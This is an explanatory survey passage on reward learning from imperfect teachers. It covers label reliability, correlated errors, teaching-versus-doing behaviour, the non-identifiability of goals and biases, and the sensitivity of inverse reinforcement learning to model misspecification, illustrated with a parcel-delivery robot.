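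The agent can use its own rewards to estimate C, the probability that a teacher's label is correct. Suppose the parcel robot already knows the best action in some states, and 40 of the teacher's 50 labels there agree with it. Then C is about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.06. Yamagata and colleagues' method uses rewards in a similar way. The estimate applies to other states only if the teacher is equally reliable there, and the states the robot has not yet mastered may also be hard for people.

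For demonstrations, the corresponding unknown is β. Hao and colleagues found that an agent that estimated β from the data did worse than one that knew it, but still much better than one that ignored the demonstrations. One of their two methods for estimating β divides a hand-picked constant by the entropy of the expert's choices.

The experts in that test knew the true values, so a steady choice was usually a good one. A misinformed expert who steadily picks the wrong action would also get a high β. The model can allow for this through λ, the expert's knowledgeability. If the agent assumes a low λ, its estimate of the expert's beliefs can move far from its estimate of the true values, and the expert's choices then have little effect on its estimate of the true values. But someone has to supply λ, so this protects the agent only if that person already suspects the expert.

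### Mistakes that repeat

Even the correct value of C can mislead an agent if the teacher's errors are not independent. Suppose a teacher misunderstands one action in ten and judges it by that misunderstanding every time, and also presses the wrong key for an eighth of all labels. Overall, 80 percent of the labels are correct, so C = 0.8 is accurate on average. The table shows how confident an agent should be that an action is optimal after a run of "right" labels, if it considers that action alone.

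| "Right" labels in a row | If the agent assumes independent errors | If it models the misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 90% |

Repeated labels can rule out accidental errors but not a misunderstanding by the teacher, so the correct probability that the action is optimal never rises above 90 percent. After ten labels, the robot should reject the action once its own experience counts against it by more than 9 to 1. If the robot assumes that the teacher's errors are independent, it will keep favoring the action until the evidence against it reaches a million to one.

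Checking whether the teacher's repeated labels agree makes this worse, because they agree 78 percent of the time, which implies a C of 0.875 instead of 0.8. A second teacher is more useful. If two such teachers have unrelated misunderstandings and both keep approving an action, the odds in favour of that action approach 81 to 1.

Habits have the same effect on demonstrations. If a porter turns left ten times without thinking, a robot that assumes β = 0.3 will treat the turns as evidence, at about 8,100 to 1, that the right-hand hallway is worse.

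Rewards correct a teacher's repeated mistake only if they provide evidence faster than the teacher does. Suppose the left hallway is worth 5 points and the right hallway is worth either 6 or 4, and rewards vary around these values with a standard deviation of 3. If the right hallway is actually worth 6, each trip down it multiplies the odds that it is worth 6 by about 1.25 on average. Each label from a teacher who always calls that hallway "wrong" divides those odds by 4. If the teacher labels more than about one trip in six, the robot will become more convinced of the mistake the more often it takes the right hallway. Trips down the left hallway provide no evidence about the right one.

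Giving each teacher a separate β does not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can keep a fixed error even when each teacher's β reflects a stated limit on their mistakes and the data are good enough to bring the feasible-set method arbitrarily close to the truth. In one version of their portal test, the first teacher knew one portal, the second knew two, and the twentieth knew them all. Going from one teacher to twenty reduced the error from 0.428 to 0.002 with the feasible-set method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy. Both methods treated all twenty teachers as equally reliable, including the one who knew every portal.

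### Teachers who change

In the reviewer's example, a trainer teaches a rat to pull a chain by rewarding easier steps first, and so is deliberately inconsistent. Griffith and colleagues relied on the agent's own rewards to correct for this once the labels stop.

Much of the early praise is harmless because Advise keeps a separate tally for each state. Approaching the chain is still correct from the far side of the cage. The conflict arises beside the chain, where the agent can either touch it or pull it. If the trainer praised touching ten times and then stopped, pulling would need ten "right" labels to match it. A rat can learn from the missing reward, but silence doesn't change Advise's tally. The reply therefore works if pulling the chain earns the agent a reward separate from the trainer's labels. If those labels are the only evidence that pulling is the goal, the agent may keep touching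 the chain for a long time.

A teacher's choices may also change as the teacher learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. Suppose an observer knows only that this person's average regret per film tends to zero. The observer can do almost as well as the person by always recommending the person's last choice, since the recommendations repeat the person's mistakes one step later.

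Working out how much the person likes each genre is harder, and the paper proves that no method can guarantee it for every learner of this kind. Someone who settles on thrillers may never again reveal whether they find westerns dull or just less good. The observer can recover the values if the person chooses by softmax and their estimates approach the true values, because a person choosing by softmax still picks the other genres now and then. The proof requires the observer to know β and the sum of the values.

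### Showing and doing

People also behave differently when they want someone to learn from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who considers what an observer would infer from each possible path:

P(path | goal) ∝ P(observer infers the goal | path)^α

The observer in this formula assumes the teacher is simply doing the task. The parameter α sets how strongly the teacher prefers informative paths.

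Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be going to the front desk or the workshop. Porters heading for the desk take each of two routes 45 percent of the time. Porters heading for the workshop take the first of these routes 9 percent of the time and the second 1 percent. The desk is therefore 83 percent likely if a porter takes the first route and 98 percent likely if the porter takes the second. A porter who only wants to deliver the parcel to the desk has no reason to prefer either route, but at α = 5, a porter who is teaching takes the second 69 percent of the time.

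The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals and 59 online participants. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, while others, the teachers, earned one if a partner could learn the goal from watching them. For two of the goals, the model predicted that teachers would prefer a particular approach. They used it in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the other participants. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the teachers swerved more often, perhaps to show that they were heading straight for the corner.

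In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. People doing the task took efficient routes. Those teaching it walked over several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing the task. Both groups earned equally many points.

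Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the person is just doing the task. The algorithm recovered the tile values more accurately from the teachers' paths, so in this case the agent benefited from the teaching despite its wrong assumption about intent.

The result may depend on detours carrying no penalty. If every step lost a point, an agent using a softmax model would have to interpret the teacher's stepping back and forth as carelessness or as a sign that those tiles were valuable. It might then copy the pacing, unless it also received its own rewards and so soon learned that pacing earns nothing.

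### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

To correct for a teacher's mistakes, an agent needs some idea of what counts as a mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether the agent could learn this from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy p(R). The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. The agent knows the policy perfectly and tries to recover both p and R.

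It can't, because some planner connects any reward to any policy. Suppose a porter always turns left. At least four explanations fit:

- The porter wants parcels delivered and plans well.
- The porter wants nothing and turns left regardless.
- The porter likes turning left and considers only the next step.
- The porter wants parcels to go astray and always picks the worst action for that purpose.

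All four predict the same behaviour, but a robot that accepts the last one will try to lose parcels. Whatever policy the robot adopts, some reward consistent with the porter's behaviour makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

Watching the porter in a second building can resolve the ambiguity that comes from potential shaping, which arises even when the agent knows how the porter plans. It can't resolve the ambiguity here, because the agent doesn't know how the porter plans, and some way of planning could account for whatever the porter does in the second building.

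When many explanations fit a teacher's behavior, the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner p and the reward R. Given any explanation, a short extra program can compute the policy by applying p to R, and another can turn that policy into an empty explanation such as "turns left regardless of the goal". These empty explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest possible explanation.

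The explanation with the opposite goal is also about as short as the original. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R), then the pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same policy as (p, R), and its description is longer by little more than two minus signs. This generalizes the problem with labels, where C = 0.8 and C = 0.2 implied the same rate of agreement.

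The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to include the size of that difference and the reason for it. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and with the order of questions. If the reasonable explanation is 20 bits longer, the simplicity prior makes it about a million times less probable than an empty one. Observations can't change that ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

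The argument from opposite goals doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it does assume that the agent considers every conceivable planner. Designers avoid this by choosing a planner such as the softmax. The theorem implies that they can't infer this choice from the behaviour they use it to interpret, so they have to justify it in some other way.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a minimal set. They consider the softmax too strong an assumption because it treats every mistake as noise and can't represent bias.

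Another approach is to study people's mistakes in tasks where the goal is known. If one hallway is worth 3 points more than the other and the porter takes it 71 percent of the time, then β is 0.3. The robot can use that value when it doesn't know the goal. With more data, it could learn a whole planner instead of a single number. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps and found significant practical difficulties. The method also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks, but a porter may be more careful in a test than on an ordinary day.

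Researchers can also build known biases into the model of the person. Evans and colleagues did this for people who overvalue immediate rewards, and Singh and colleagues for people who are sensitive to risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

The agent could also ask people what they want, or have them compare outcomes. This helps if people make different mistakes when they talk than when they act. But answering a question is also behaviour, so the agent still needs an assumption about how answers relate to goals.

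Rewards help only if they define the task. An agent using Advise doesn't need to know why a teacher mislabels an action, because its reward specifies what counts as success. An assistant meant to serve the porter's own goals has no such reward, so it can learn where every hallway leads and still not know where the porter wanted to go.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct model of the teacher doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order.

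*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already proved that a wrong β is harmless by this measure. If a porter takes the better hallway 71 percent of the time, an agent that assumes β is 0.3 infers a difference of 3 points between the hallways, and an agent that assumes β is 1 infers a difference of 0.9 points, but both rank the hallways in the same order. This assumes that the agent knows the porter's policy exactly. With only three demonstrations, as in the first example of the parcel robot, β also affects how confident the robot should be.

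The size of the difference also matters if the robot has to weigh something the porter doesn't. Suppose the robot loses 2 points in battery power by taking the better hallway, while the porter loses none. A robot that assumes β = 0.3 will use that hallway, while one that assumes β = 1 will avoid it.

Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward very wrong. Suppose a reward function gives 900 points for entering a corridor and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so an observer who assumes 0.9 can't tell whether these terms are part of the porter's reward. At 0.91, using the corridor loses 10 points, and scaling up both rewards would make the loss as large as we like. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward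 at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, which they describe as very large. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary by far more than these small errors.

Errors about where actions lead have the same effect. Suppose a hallway leads to the office 90 percent of the time and to the storeroom otherwise, and the reward is 100 for the office and −900 for the storeroom. The average reward is then zero. If the true figure is 89 percent, the average is −10. The agent can measure the real probabilities itself, but the porter's choices depend on what the porter believes they are, and the agent can't learn those beliefs from its own trips.

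Small errors in the observed policy can also matter, because they can reverse the ranking of the hallways and move the distance from 0 to its maximum of 1. For example, when β is 0.3, the porter goes left 50.15 percent of the time if the left hallway is better by 0.02 points, and 49.85 percent of the time if it is worse by 0.02 points.

In this last case, however, the robot loses only 0.02 points a trip. The measure doesn't include how much value a mistake loses, so the theorem is less worrying than it sounds for an agent that only needs to perform well. The loss would be serious if the porter were much less careful than the robot assumes, because the porter could then choose almost evenly between options that differ greatly in value.

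The theorems also cover the worst case among all possible rewards, including ones with implausible bonuses of 900 points. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards that the agent considers, as long as the true one is not excluded. A Bayesian prior that favours small rewards has a similar effect without excluding any.

Villin and colleagues reach a milder conclusion for an agent that requests demonstrations in several environments. If the expert doesn't fit the assumed model, for instance because the assumed level of randomness is wrong, the guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. Their analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it measures lost reward rather than how policies are ranked. The two results are compatible because an agent can perform nearly as well as the expert and still be wrong about much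 of what the expert wants.

More data from the same teacher will not remove an error in the agent's model of that teacher. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this point about the maximum-entropy model. If that model is wrong, the reward that best fits the behaviour under it is still well defined, but may not be the teacher's own. The paper's error bounds cover mistakes in estimating the policy and the values, but not the mismatch between the model and the teacher.

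An agent that receives its own rewards could discover such an error by trying the actions the error affects. After a few trips through the corridor, it would learn that the 10-point penalty doesn't exist. But a robot that is very confident in the penalty it inferred will never make those trips.
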